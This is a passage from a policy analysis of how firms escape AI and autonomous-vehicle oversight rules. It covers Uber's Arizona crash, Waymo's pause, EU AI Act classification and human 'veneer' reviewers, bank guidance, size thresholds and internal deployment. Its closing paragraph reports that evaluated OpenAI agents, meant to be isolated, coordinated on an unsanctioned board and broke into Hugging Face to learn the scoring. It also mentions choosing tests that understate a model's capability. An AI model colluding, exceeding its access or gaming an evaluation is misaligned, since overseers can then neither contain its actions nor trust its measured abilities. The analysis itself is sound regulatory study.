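The board also found that Uber had supervised its operators poorly. In autumn 2017 Uber had cut the crew from two people to one, which allowed it to run more test cars. Its cameras could show whether operators were paying attention, but it rarely checked the recordings. It had also switched off Volvo's emergency braking while Uber's system was driving. The board listed Arizona's insufficient oversight as a further contributing factor, along with the pedestrian's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs.

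The evidence only partly supports the claim that California's rule pushed a dangerous activity into Arizona, where it killed someone. Uber reduced the crew almost a year after the move, and the California permit conditions that the board describes require a trained person to monitor the car, but not two people. The same crash might therefore have happened in San Francisco. California would have reviewed Uber's application first, but the board knew of no comprehensive study of whether such state rules make testing safer.

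Eight days after the crash, Ducey suspended Uber's testing in Arizona, although the state kept its light rules for other companies. The crash also led to stricter oversight in Pennsylvania, where officials told the board that it had strongly influenced their new testing guidance, which calls for a second operator or enhanced training above 25 miles per hour. Uber resumed testing in Pittsburgh in December 2018, with two people in each car, a maximum speed of 25 miles per hour, and a camera that sounded a chime when the driver looked away. Pennsylvania's permit was voluntary, but all six companies testing there had obtained one.

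### Waymo's nationwide pause

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, responded very differently to a restriction in California. On 11 November 2026 the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways after several had driven into construction zones. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that Waymo then stopped freeway rides in every market, although the order covered only California. Rides on city streets continued, but the freeway pause also affected Phoenix, Miami and Austin, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026).

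If California's order caused the wider pause, the leakage rate was negative at first, because driverless freeway travel fell both inside and outside California. But Waymo might have paused without the order. According to Dnistran in *Waymo Pulls Its Robotaxis Off All U.S. Highways After California Ban*, Waymo said it paused to evaluate the cars' performance, and a fault that matters on a freeway near San Francisco may also matter near Phoenix. The pause was also temporary, so it does not show that Waymo permanently adopted a California standard elsewhere.

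Uber's dispute was about a permit, whereas the DMV had concluded that Waymo's freeway driving was an imminent hazard. Waymo also had passengers in several states who could lose confidence in it, and it needed the DMV's approval to return to California's freeways. This suggests that when a regulator finds a dangerous fault in a widely used agent, the supplier may act everywhere. A rule that only adds labour costs gives deployers no similar reason to spend money where the rule doesn't apply.

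### Products kept out of Europe

Companies have also kept AI products out of the EU. Lancieri and colleagues report that Meta and Apple delayed or avoided launching their latest AI models there, citing legal uncertainty. OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, which can operate websites for its user, in July 2025, but initially left out the European Economic Area and Switzerland. Article 14 did not apply at the time, so these decisions are poor evidence of how companies respond to its oversight duties. They may have had more to do with other laws, such as the GDPR.

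When a supplier withholds an agent from the EU, European firms' responses determine whether any activity moves elsewhere. If they do without the agent, they abandon the activity they would have used it for. If their clients send the work to a foreign company that has the agent, the activity has moved, but the AI Act may still apply because people in the EU use the output. If a firm in Dublin reaches the agent through a VPN, it remains a deployer in the EU. An analyst would need to follow the customers' work after the supplier's announcement to tell these cases apart.

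Studies of where companies invest or locate would be better evidence than announcements, if they separated AI agents from the rest of the technology industry. Neither Lancieri and colleagues' article nor Marwala's contains an estimate from such a study, and none of the cases here shows how many decisions by agents moved because of an oversight rule.

### How much the rules differ

The gain from moving depends on the destination's rules as well as those at home. Legal Theory Blog's *Backer on China's Regulation of Agentic AI in Comparative Perspective* (2026) summarises a comparison by Larry Catá Backer of thirteen laws, policies and guidelines relevant to agents. They differ in legal force and purpose:

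- The EU has binding legislation, which Backer sees as centred on fundamental rights, although its human oversight duties do not apply yet.
- China issued its *Implementation Opinions on the Standardized Application and Innovative Development of Intelligent Agents* in 2026. The document deals specifically with agents, and Backer connects it to modernisation under the coordination of the party and state.
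- The US documents in the comparison are presidential orders and memoranda. Backer sees their purpose as a combination of market sovereignty and national security. Presidents can also reverse their predecessors' orders, as happened in January 2025.
- Japan has binding legislation too, but its title, the *Act on Promotion of AI-Related Technologies*, suggests a different emphasis from the EU's.

Backer finds that governments often mean different things by the same words, including "autonomy" and "oversight". He also suggests that their rules may differ less than their rhetoric. An analyst should therefore compare specific duties. For Larkfield, this means checking whether the other country requires someone to watch an agent that rejects job applicants, whether that person must be able to stop it, and what happens if a company does not comply. A national AI strategy that praises human oversight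 without requiring it would not change how much Larkfield could save by moving.

### Extending a rule to follow the activity

Governments can respond to displacement by changing what triggers a rule, as the United States did with advanced AI chips. A control on exporting chips to China does not by itself stop a Chinese company from using the same chips remotely in another country. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...* (November 2026), a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. Keeping the chips outside China is therefore no longer enough to avoid the control, which now also depends on who uses them remotely.

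The AI Act's output clause is similar, since it covers an agent's results when they are used in the EU, even if the agent runs elsewhere. But chips are physical goods from few suppliers, and a large data centre is hard to hide. A ranking of job applicants can be emailed across a border with no sign of whether an agent produced it or whether anyone checked it. A legislator who copies the wider trigger without a way to detect the activity may extend the rule on paper while leaving p close to zero.

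## Checking for moves into uncovered sectors, categories and small firms

A firm can also escape an oversight rule without leaving the country. Marlow could keep its agent in Dublin, with the same servers and applicants, and change only how it describes the agent, who formally makes the decision, or which company does the work. To check for such moves, an analyst has to find each limit on the rule's coverage within the country and work out what it would cost a firm to move outside it.

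### Three tiers of avoidance

Yew and colleagues sort the ways around the AI Act into three tiers, according to how much of the law a firm still faces:

- **Scope.** The firm argues that the Act does not apply at all, for example because its product is not an "AI system" as the Act defines one.
- **Exemptions.** The system is within the Act's scope, but the firm fits it into an exemption, such as those for scientific research and open-source software.
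- **Categories.** The firm accepts that the Act applies and aims for a lighter category. It may present its system as less risky, or itself as a deployer instead of a provider.

In an American precedent for the third tier, Chrysler designed a small car in 2001 to count as a light truck, because light trucks had to meet easier environmental standards than passenger cars.

Most of these strategies are still hypothetical, with little documented use. Yew and colleagues also warn that courts have not yet interpreted the Act and may reject some of the arguments.

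One argument in the first tier already looks weak. The Act's preamble excludes software that follows rules "defined solely by natural persons". Yew and colleagues suggest that a firm could wrap an AI system in ordinary software and claim this exclusion. Marlow, for example, might have its agent write a scoring formula each week and let a simple program apply it to applicants. But the agent would have written the formula, so its rules would not be defined solely by people.

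The category tier deserves more attention because most of the Act's duties depend on whether a system is high-risk, and the provider is the first to judge that.

### How the Act classifies a general-purpose agent

Annex III covers recruitment and assessing people's creditworthiness. Whether a system falls under the list depends on its intended purpose, which the Act defines as the use the provider intends, as shown by its instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. A provider that sells an agent for "office work" and never mentions hiring or lending therefore appears not to have supplied a high-risk system, even if the agent can rank job applicants well.

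Yew and colleagues expect some firms to take advantage of this. In their example, a company makes a product for schools, which would be high-risk, but presents it as a general-purpose model with education as one of many uses. The company then reaches the same pupils with fewer duties. They note that companies already offer schools and universities technologies described as general-purpose.

A product labelled "general" can still have a specific purpose. If the company's website shows teachers how to grade essays with the product, that sales material is evidence of an educational purpose. An analyst can compare the uses a supplier's legal documents exclude with those its advertisements, templates and customer stories promote.

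A deeper difficulty, according to Gardhouse and colleagues, is that the Act tacitly assumes that a system's risks stay fairly stable after release and that each company has a clear role. An agent that reconciles invoices one day and ranks applicants the next does not fit those assumptions, because the change of use may take one typed instruction.

### What Article 6(3) filters out

Some systems used in an Annex III area still escape the high-risk class. Article 6(3) removes a system that poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, including because it does not materially influence a decision. The system must meet at least one of four conditions:

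| Condition in Article 6(3) | What it might cover at Marlow |
|---|---|
| It performs a narrow procedural task | Finding duplicate applications |
| It improves work that a person has already completed | Polishing a letter that a recruiter wrote |
| It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it | Flagging that a recruiter has become much stricter |
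| It does preparatory work for an assessment | Translating applications into English |

The filter does not apply to systems that profile people, meaning that they automatically process personal data to evaluate things such as work performance or financial situation. A system in an Annex III area that does this is always high-risk. Marlow's agent evaluates applicants to rank them, so the filter does not apply to it. Nor would it apply to an agent that scores people for loans.

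A firm might respond by dividing the agent into separate tools that may each look preparatory. For example, one tool could translate job applications and another could summarise them, and a recruiter could then use the summaries to choose whom to interview. The summarising tool still influences the decision if it leaves out most of what weaker applicants wrote and the recruiter reads only the summaries. An analyst can test this by giving recruiters the full applications for a sample of cases and seeing how often their choices change.

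Providers apply the filter themselves. They must document why they think a system is not high-risk, but no authority has to agree before the system goes on sale. Yew and colleagues recommend that the EU consider requiring independent third-party risk assessments.

### When a deployer becomes a provider

Moving a general-purpose agent into a high-risk use does not always remove the duties. It may transfer them. Under Article 25, a company takes on the provider's duties if it does any of three things:

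- It puts its own name on a high-risk system already on the market.
- It substantially modifies such a system, and the system remains high-risk.
- It changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, so that it becomes high-risk.

Suppose Marlow buys an agent whose documentation covers only office work, then instructs the agent to rank job applicants. Marlow has probably changed the agent's intended purpose, which would make Marlow the provider of a high-risk recruitment system. It would then have to meet the design requirements in Article 14, although it did not design the agent and may be unable to alter it.

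The original supplier would normally have to share information and technical access. It is exempt if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. A single line in the terms of use can therefore leave the customer with the legal responsibility while the supplier keeps the technical knowledge. Yew and colleagues expect suppliers to define their products' purposes narrowly for this reason.

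They expect deployers to be careful too. A deployer could adjust a high-risk system with written instructions instead of retraining it, and then argue that this was not a substantial modification, even if the effect was the same. This argument helps only with the second trigger, because a written instruction can be enough to change a system's purpose.

The transfer of duties also changes the exit condition because Larkfield, as a provider, would have to pay for a quality management system, which costs about €137,000 a year on Renda and colleagues' top estimate. Adding this to the €150,000 from the 2% rule raises Larkfield's C to €287,000. If all its clients were overseas, moving the work abroad for €200,000 a year would now save money, which it would not have done before.

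Larkfield could lawfully avoid the extra cost by buying an agent designed for recruitment. It might also evade the rules by using the general-purpose agent and saying nothing. This would be hard to detect because only Larkfield and perhaps its supplier can see the instructions that would reveal it.

### Reviewers who change the category but not the risk

Many laws treat a decision differently when a person makes it, which gives firms a reason to add a human reviewer mainly for legal purposes. Yew and colleagues call this a human "veneer". They suggest that a firm might place a person between an AI system and the outside world, then argue that the system falls outside the Act's definition because it only gives advice and has no real autonomy. In the United States, some scholars have argued that makers of medical software can similarly avoid regulation by having a health professional review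 the output.

The argument is a doubtful reading of the AI Act. The Act defines AI systems to include those with "varying levels of autonomy" and lists recommendations among their outputs, so a tool that only advises can still qualify.

A human reviewer is more likely to affect whether a law applies when coverage depends on how much an AI system contributed to a decision. Yew and colleagues report that Workday, which sells recruitment software, has proposed policies that would cover AI only when it is a "controlling" factor in an important decision. An employer could then argue that a score was only one of the things its recruiter considered.

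We can learn little about risk from the reviewer's legal role. For example, suppose that in one month at Marlow the agent wrongly rejects 200 of the 10,000 applicants.

| | Time per application | Hours a month | Wrong rejections caught | Wrong rejections left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reviewer | – | 0 | 0 | 200 |
| Nominal reviewer | 9 seconds | 25 | 10 | 190 |
| Careful reviewer | 3 minutes | 500 | 140 | 60 |

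If a rule depends only on whether a person makes the final decision, Marlow falls into the same category whether its reviewer is nominal or careful. The nominal reviewer costs a twentieth as much and removes 5% of the errors. The firm may become less cautious if its managers believe that someone is checking. And if nominal review takes the system outside the Act, Article 14 no longer requires the firm to have tools to counter over-reliance on AI, as Yew and colleagues observe.

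An inspector can test reviewers by inserting cases with known errors and counting how many they catch. This is more informative than measuring how often reviewers overrule the agent, because a low rate could mean that the agent makes few mistakes. An inspector can also check how much time reviewers have for each case, whether they see the original application, and whether overruling the agent counts against them.

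### US banks and the model-risk guidance

In April 2026, American bank regulators left generative and agentic AI out of their new guidance on "model risk", the danger that a bank loses money or makes bad decisions because it relies on a faulty or misused quantitative model. The Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation issued the guidance to replace guidance from 2011. The covering letter, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2, does not mention agents. The exclusion is in a footnote to the attached text, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, where the agencies describe both kinds of AI as "novel and rapidly evolving".

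If a bank approves loans with a traditional statistical model, the guidance describes how to test the model, monitor it and have independent experts challenge it. The guidance no longer applies if the bank replaces the model with an agent, even though the agent may be harder to understand and able to do more.

But a bank would gain little by switching for this reason. The guidance sets no enforceable standards, and examiners will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, so C is low in the exit condition. The agencies expect the guidance to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, though it may also matter to smaller banks with many complex models.

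Banks that use agents still have other duties. The agencies can act against violations of law and against "unsafe or unsound practices" that result from poor management of model risk. Consumer law also applies whatever tool a bank uses, so a bank whose agent refuses someone a loan must still be able to give specific reasons. Under the same footnote that excludes agents, a bank's own risk management should determine the right controls for agents.

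Regulators have since filled part of the gap. In its April bulletin, *Model Risk Management* (2026), the OCC said the agencies planned to ask for information about banks' use of generative and agentic AI. In October, *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) reported that the Federal Reserve and two other US regulators were questioning banks about advanced AI, including whether the banks could control increasingly autonomous systems.

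On 4 November the OCC issued a framework for its examiners that mainly covers the systems the April guidance left out. In it, the agency replaces the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". OCC (2026) suggests classifying a system by the possible consequences of failure, how much authority the bank has given it and how closely people oversee it, rather than by its technical sophistication. By that standard, a simple program that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. A bank could not escape its classification by changing the technology while leaving the agent's powers the same.

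The OCC's supervisory framework distinguishes a "human in the loop", who approves an action before it happens, from a "human on the loop", who monitors the system and can intervene, but it does not require banks to have either. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), the framework creates no new regulatory expectations or enforceable requirements, though it indicates what examiners may ask.

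The OCC's framework also leaves out many banks, because state agencies supervise about 79% of US banks (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*). The state agencies' umbrella group published its own questions and risk tiers for examiners in September. A bank could in principle choose a national or state charter partly because of such differences, but it has little reason to when the questions are non-binding.

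The SR 26-2 exclusion is real but narrower than it first appears, because other laws still hold banks responsible for the results of agents' work. Those laws do not specifically require a person who can halt an agent. The exclusion is not evidence that any bank moved work to agents to escape the guidance, and banks had stronger reasons to adopt them, such as lower costs. An analyst who finds a similar exclusion should check which other laws cover the activity before counting it as unregulated.

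### Tesla's drivers in California

Tesla's ride-hailing service in the San Francisco Bay Area shows how having a human driver can change a machine's legal category. Tesla started the service in July 2025 and called it a "robotaxi" service, but a person sits behind the wheel and uses the company's "Full Self-Driving" software. NDTV's *Elon Musk's California Robotaxi Plan Faces Roadblock* reports that both the state regulator and Tesla's disclosures to customers treat this software as driver assistance. Tesla therefore did not need California's permits for driverless cars. It held only the entry-level permit from the state's DMV.

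In March 2025, the California Public Utilities Commission gave Tesla a charter permit, the kind that covers chauffeur services. Electrek (2026) reported a year later that a senior commission official had confirmed that Tesla was "not subject to the autonomous vehicle program reporting requirements". Waymo and Zoox, which run driverless cars, have to file data that the commission publishes each quarter.

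The driverless permits are hard to obtain. Waymo logged more than 13 million test miles between 2014 and 2023 and needed seven approvals before it could charge for driverless rides in California, according to CBT News. The authorities can also restrict a permit, as the DMV did when it barred Waymo from the state's freeways.

Tesla pays a driver for each car, and many oversight rules try to secure an attentive driver. In that sense, California's rule may have worked, and not every Tesla ride should count as unsupervised autonomy that escaped it. But the public lost information, because without comparable reports outsiders cannot easily tell how often Tesla's drivers intervene or fail to. That information matters because drivers can fail to supervise, as in Uber's fatal Arizona crash, when the driver was watching a television show.

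Tesla may have kept the drivers because its software was not ready to operate without them in the Bay Area, not because of the rule. It ran a small pilot robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, where the requirements were lighter, but differences in roads and stages of testing could also explain that choice.

Tesla has since obtained permission to go further in neighbouring Nevada. In August 2026 the state approved applications from Tesla, Waymo and Aviari to carry paying passengers in fully autonomous vehicles in Clark County, which includes Las Vegas. Nevada Department of Business & Industry's *Nevada Transportation Authority Approves Autonomous Vehicle Network Applications* (2026) gives Tesla's limit as 5,000 vehicles in the first twelve months after it receives its permit, and 1,000 for each of the others. These limits do not show how many cars each company is running or whether oversight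 pushed any of them out of California. Waymo applied in Nevada while also operating under California's driverless permits.

California rejected a similar argument in 2016, when Uber said its supervised test cars did not need a permit. How a regulator classifies an agent depends on the wording of the law and on what the company is testing or selling, so an analyst cannot predict it from the presence of a supervisor alone.

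### Size thresholds in AI law

Other limits on coverage depend on the company rather than the technology. The most prominent American examples are state laws for frontier developers, the companies that train the most powerful models.

| Law | Threshold | Effect of the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | A model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and annual revenue above $500 million for the fullest duties | Smaller frontier developers must still report serious incidents and publish basic information, but need no full safety framework |
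| New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027 | As amended, the same $500 million revenue line | The main duties fall on developers above the line |
| EU AI Act, small and medium-sized firms | Fewer than 250 staff, and turnover of at most €50 million or a balance sheet of at most €43 million | Lower maximum fines, simpler technical documentation and easier access to official test programmes |
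| EU AI Act, small mid-caps | Fewer than 750 staff, and turnover of at most €150 million or a balance sheet of at most €129 million | Some of the same relief, including lower maximum fines |

The American laws concern the companies that train frontier models, so they are not oversight rules for firms like Marlow. A bank or recruiter that uses someone else's agent is outside them whatever its size. The EU's relief applies to firms like Marlow, but it does not exempt them from the oversight duties in Articles 14 and 26.

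Firms cannot easily get below these thresholds by splitting into subsidiaries. SB 53 counts the revenue of affiliated companies, and the EU's definition of a small firm generally counts the staff and turnover of companies under common control, so Larkfield would gain nothing by forming eight subsidiaries. The work could still move to independent small firms, much as unrelated foreign branches took customers from British banks.

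Developers could also avoid rules triggered by computing power. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk", which brings extra duties, if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. Yew and colleagues describe several ways to avoid this classification. A developer could use a large model to train a smaller one that performs almost as well, or spread the training over many devices so that the total is hard to measure. It could also choose tests that make the model look less capable, since high capability can also trigger the classification.

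### Evidence that firms stay below thresholds

Firms respond to size thresholds in other fields. The best-known evidence comes from France, where many labour laws begin to apply when a firm has 50 employees. For example, the firm must set up bodies to represent its workers and follow more demanding procedures for mass redundancies.

Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, studied the effect of French labour laws that apply to firms with 50 or more employees. In data from 1995 to 2007, they found a cluster of firms just below 50 employees and a sharp drop at 50. Without the laws, the number of firms should fall smoothly as size increases. Using a model of how managers choose the size of their firms, they estimated that the laws cost firms the equivalent of a 2.3% tax on labour. They put the loss to the French economy at 3.4% of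 GDP if wages could not fully adjust, although that figure depends much more on the model than the cluster does.

Some of those firms may have been larger than they claimed. Askenazy, Breda and colleagues found that the cluster at 49 employees was much weaker in payroll records than in firms' self-reported figures. An analyst looking for clustering among AI firms should therefore use records that firms cannot easily adjust, and compare the pattern before and after the rule.

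Some American companies have also kept themselves under a financial threshold. After the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 required public companies to assess their internal financial controls and have an auditor check them. Regulators repeatedly postponed these requirements for companies whose outside shareholders held less than $75 million in shares. *Unintended Consequences of Granting Small Firms Exemptions from Securities Regulation* (Gao, Wu and Zimmerman, 2009) compared companies that had a reason to stay under that limit with similar companies that did not. Some of the companies with a reason to stay under it invested less, paid out more cash to shareholders, reduced the number of shares that outsiders held, released more bad news and reported lower earnings.

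Neither result is a leakage rate, because measuring leakage requires following the orders as well as counting the firms. A French firm that stops at 49 workers may turn down orders, which is abandonment. Those orders move outside the perimeter if a rival with 30 workers takes them, but further inside it if a firm with 500 does.

### A tiny firm with many agents

Headcount was a tolerable measure of risk when firms had to hire more people to do more. In France, a firm that stayed at 49 employees usually gave up some growth, which limited how many firms found it worthwhile. An agent's operator can rent more computing power instead of hiring, and so stay small while giving up little growth. More firms may therefore choose to stay under the threshold, and some will do so without even considering it.

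Suppose three people in Galway set up a recruitment agency whose AI agents make one million decisions a year, as many as Larkfield's. The agency charges €1 per decision, so its turnover is €1 million. It is among the smallest in the industry by headcount and revenue, but it affects as many applicants as a group with a turnover of €40 million.

The maximum fine also depends on turnover. At 3%, the Galway agency could pay at most €30,000, compared with €1.2 million for Larkfield. With a 5% chance of being caught, the agency's expected fine is €1,500 a year. Even the 2% rule would cost it €150,000, at the same prices as Larkfield. Full review would cost €2.6 million, more than twice its revenue. If the three founders each spent 1,700 hours only reviewing decisions, they would get through about 102,000, or 10% of the total.

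Revenue is a somewhat better measure than headcount, because a firm with more clients usually earns more. But competition among agents may push prices down, and a firm's agents could then make many more decisions for the same revenue. A firm can also use an agent for work it does not sell. Better measures of risk would be the number of people an agent affects, the money it can move, or the number of actions it takes without review. However, a regulator can look up a firm's headcount and revenue in existing records, while nobody yet keeps comparable records of what its agents do.

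### The case for exempting small firms

Small-firm exemptions still have good reasons behind them, since some compliance costs hardly change with a firm's size. If documentation costs €100,000 a year, it adds 10 cents to each of Larkfield's million decisions and 83 cents to each of Marlow's 120,000. A uniform rule therefore gives Larkfield an advantage unrelated to how carefully it uses its agent. The GDPR raised the cost of data about twice as much for the smallest firms as for the largest.

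An exemption may also prevent other forms of displacement. If small Irish agencies could not afford to comply, they might close, and some clients might turn to foreign agencies that no oversight rule covers. Authorities with few inspectors may reduce more harm by concentrating on the firms that make most of the decisions.

How much protection is lost through an exemption depends on how clients react to it. Suppose that agents in a sector make 1,000 unreviewed decisions a day, 50 of them at firms small enough to be exempt. A rule cuts the number at larger firms from 950 to 350. If the small firms carry on as before, the total falls to 400, and the exemption seems to do little harm. If clients move to the small firms because they charge less, and unreviewed decisions there rise by 150, the leakage rate is 25% and the total is 550. The small firms' share has then risen from 5% to 36%. A legislator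 who judges the exemption by their share before the rule would miss most of the lost protection.

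## Checking for moves into internal corporate use

Large firms cannot use a small-firm exemption, but some may be able to avoid a rule by never selling the agent. Product safety laws usually apply once a company sells or releases a product, since that is when it can first harm the public. An AI developer that uses an agent only in its own business may never trigger such a law, even if the agent writes code, starts training runs and has access to most of the company's servers.

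Kwon and Casper (2026) call this "internal deployment" in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* and explain why it can carry more risk than a public release. Developers often use internal versions of their models that comply with any request, because the refusals built into public versions get in the way of research. Employees can change an internal agent's instructions and connect it to other agents. Outsiders also learn little about these agents, since there are no customers to complain and no independent researchers to test them.

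A US federal bill from 2025, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, shows how a rule triggered by release can fail to cover internal use. It would require developers of advanced AI to take part in a government evaluation programme, and prohibit them from deploying a system if they did not. But the bill defines deploying as giving access "outside the custody of the developer", so the prohibition would never apply to a system that a company kept in-house. The company would arguably still have to hand over code and model weights on request, but officials would need to know that the system existed before they could ask.

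### Ordinary firms that build their own agents

The EU AI Act applies more broadly. It covers providers that put a system "into service", which Article 3(11) defines to include supplying it "for own use in the Union for its intended purpose". Deployers' duties depend on using a system, whether or not they have customers for it.

Suppose Larkfield stops buying its ranking agent and has its own programmers build one that no other company uses. Larkfield is then both the provider and the deployer of a high-risk system, so it takes on the design requirements in Article 14 and may need its own quality management system. Building the agent in-house would therefore increase C instead of helping Larkfield avoid the rules.

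Larkfield could run an agent that pays its suppliers without Article 14 oversight, but only because Annex III does not list that use. The same would be true if it bought the agent. For ordinary firms, an analyst should check Annex III's list of uses before asking whether a system is internal.

### The dispute over AI developers' agents

It is harder to tell whether the Act covers a developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic when it uses an unreleased model for its own research. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, an early report on internal deployment, Stix and colleagues (2025) found a significant lack of information about how companies use their systems internally. They thought some existing laws could in theory cover such use, but noted that other experts saw a possible loophole.

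Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*, examines the legal arguments in detail. He considers the question open but finds several ways in which the Act could apply:

- A developer puts an agent into service for its own use when it gives staff in the EU access to it.
- A developer's EU office is a deployer if its staff use the agent, even if the parent company built it in California.
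- If the agent runs only in California but staff in the EU use its research results, its output is used in the EU.

The Act's separate rules for general-purpose models are less clear, because Article 2 applies them to models "placed on the market" and does not mention putting a model into service. Pistillo relies on Recital 97 in the preamble, which treats a model as placed on the market once its provider builds it into its own AI system and puts that system into service. An agent is a model connected to tools and other software, so nearly every internal agent would meet this condition.

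The same recital contains the best argument for the other side. It exempts a company's own model from these duties if the company uses it only in-house, for work that is "not essential for providing a product or a service" to others and does not affect people's rights. An agent that summarises staff meetings might qualify, but a developer would find it harder to claim the exemption for an agent that writes much of the code for its next commercial model. Kwon and Casper report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said about 90% of the company's code was AI-generated.

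Pistillo also argues that if the Act covered internal systems but exempted those built on general-purpose models, it would regulate the weaker systems and leave out the most capable ones. This is a reason to doubt that legislators intended a broad exemption, but a court could still decide that the wording requires one.

Even if Pistillo is right, the Act would not necessarily require anyone to oversee the agent. Article 14 requires human oversight only for high-risk systems, and Annex III's list of high-risk uses does not include AI research. A developer would need human oversight for an agent that screened its own job applicants, but not for one that helped to train a more powerful successor.

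If its model counts as posing systemic risk, the developer might instead have to assess and reduce that risk. A voluntary code of practice explains how to comply, but it lets each company decide how much risk is acceptable. Kwon and Casper point out that the code requires detailed reports on a model only when the developer places it on the market. For a model used only internally, regulators would mostly receive a high-level description of the company's safety procedures and reports of serious incidents.

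### The exemptions for research and testing

Article 2(6) exempts AI systems and models specifically built and used "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". Under Recital 25, other systems used for research remain covered, so a general coding agent does not become exempt just because a scientist uses it.

The Act does not define scientific research, though the recital distinguishes it from research aimed at products. Pistillo looks to the EU's chemicals law, which makes a similar distinction. Under that law, scientific research takes place under controlled conditions with less than one tonne of a substance a year, while product-oriented research can include scaling up production in a pilot plant. By analogy, a developer that trained a model with a deliberate flaw to study how it behaves would be doing scientific research, while one that used an agent to make its chips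 more efficient at training the next model would be doing product research.

Neither scale nor purpose gives a reliable test. The Large Hadron Collider is enormous but plainly scientific, and a discovery made out of curiosity may end up in a product within a year. Pistillo also questions the words "systems or models". A developer could place its general-purpose model inside a system built only for research, then argue that the exemption covers the system even though the model has other uses.

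Research exemptions have invited abuse before. Yew and colleagues cite Japan, which used one in the international whaling rules to kill about 330 whales a year. They also mention American companies that relied on patent law's experimental-use exemption while trying to increase revenue, but those companies lost in court. An analyst can ask whether the people who use a supposedly scientific agent also work on products, and whether its results go into the company's commercial code.

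Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development on a system before the provider places it on the market or puts it into service, but it does not cover testing in real-world conditions. The exemption should end once staff start to rely on the agent for ordinary work.

The start of internal deployment can be hard to identify. A team might try an agent on old code in March, let it fix minor bugs in April and give it permission to change live software in June, without anyone deciding to deploy it. An analyst could use the date the agent's work first affected something outside the test, such as live software, a payment or a decision about a person.

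### What American laws and bills would reach

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act deal with internal use directly, but only for large frontier developers. According to Kwon and Casper, both laws require these companies to explain how they assess catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around its oversight. They must also send regulators confidential summaries of those assessments every quarter. Reports of critical safety incidents must state whether the incident involved internal use.

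Under both laws, a developer must review its risk assessment before it releases a model or uses it "extensively" inside the company. Neither law defines "extensively", which could refer to the number of staff who use the model, the hours it runs or how much the company depends on it. A developer that wanted to postpone the review could describe months of daily use as a trial.

The quarterly summaries may also miss changes. A developer might assess an agent in January, then give it new tools and retrain it throughout February. Each change may be too small to require disclosure under the company's own criteria, even if together they make the agent much more capable. The next summary should show that something has changed, but regulators do not receive the test results behind it. New York requires large developers to register, so its regulator will at least know which companies to ask.

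These are mainly reporting duties. They would help a regulator see when agents move into internal use, but they do not require that someone be able to stop an internal agent.

Members of Congress have proposed going further. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three federal proposals, none of which had become law by early December 2026. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, but they differ on internal use.

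| Law or proposal | When its main duties apply | Effect on an agent used only internally |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Release, with separate duties for internal use | Risk reporting, but no duty to have a person watch the agent |
| MONITOR Act | Before release | Outside the approval requirement unless the developer releases the model |
| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft | Before internal or external deployment | Government testing, and possibly required levels of human oversight |
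| FRONTIER Act | In the July version, once training passes a computing threshold | Probably reporting and audits, but no binding federal safety standards |

Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. Its approval requirement would formalise what Hashim and colleagues describe as the Trump administration's current approach. If approval took three months, a developer could use its new model internally while it waited, which would lengthen the period when only the developer had access to the most capable model.

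The SAFE AI Act would largely remove this advantage by placing government evaluators inside companies to test models before either kind of deployment. It would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, require developers to "maintain specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues think this power would effectively let the Center ban fully automated AI research. Of the three proposals, the Act is the closest to an oversight rule for internal agents.

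*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) proposes civil penalties and an emergency power to stop dangerous models. The emergency power would start almost immediately, but most other measures would not apply for 18 months. If the bill became law in January 2027, developers would have until July 2028 to expand their internal use before most of it applied.

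The FRONTIER Act's sponsor has revised the bill since July. The earlier version, U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act*, was meant to oversee both "development and deployment". *Congress moves at tech pace*, a forum post about that version, explains that any developer would have to provide transparency and incident reports after training a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers that also had $50 million in revenue and had spent $1 billion on AI development over three years would have to publish a safety framework and undergo an annual independent audit. Because the computing threshold is based on training rather than release, a developer could not avoid it by keeping the model in-house.

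Like the state laws, the federal bills would not affect firms such as Marlow or Larkfield.

### OpenAI's agents and the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026), by the evaluation group METR, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored.

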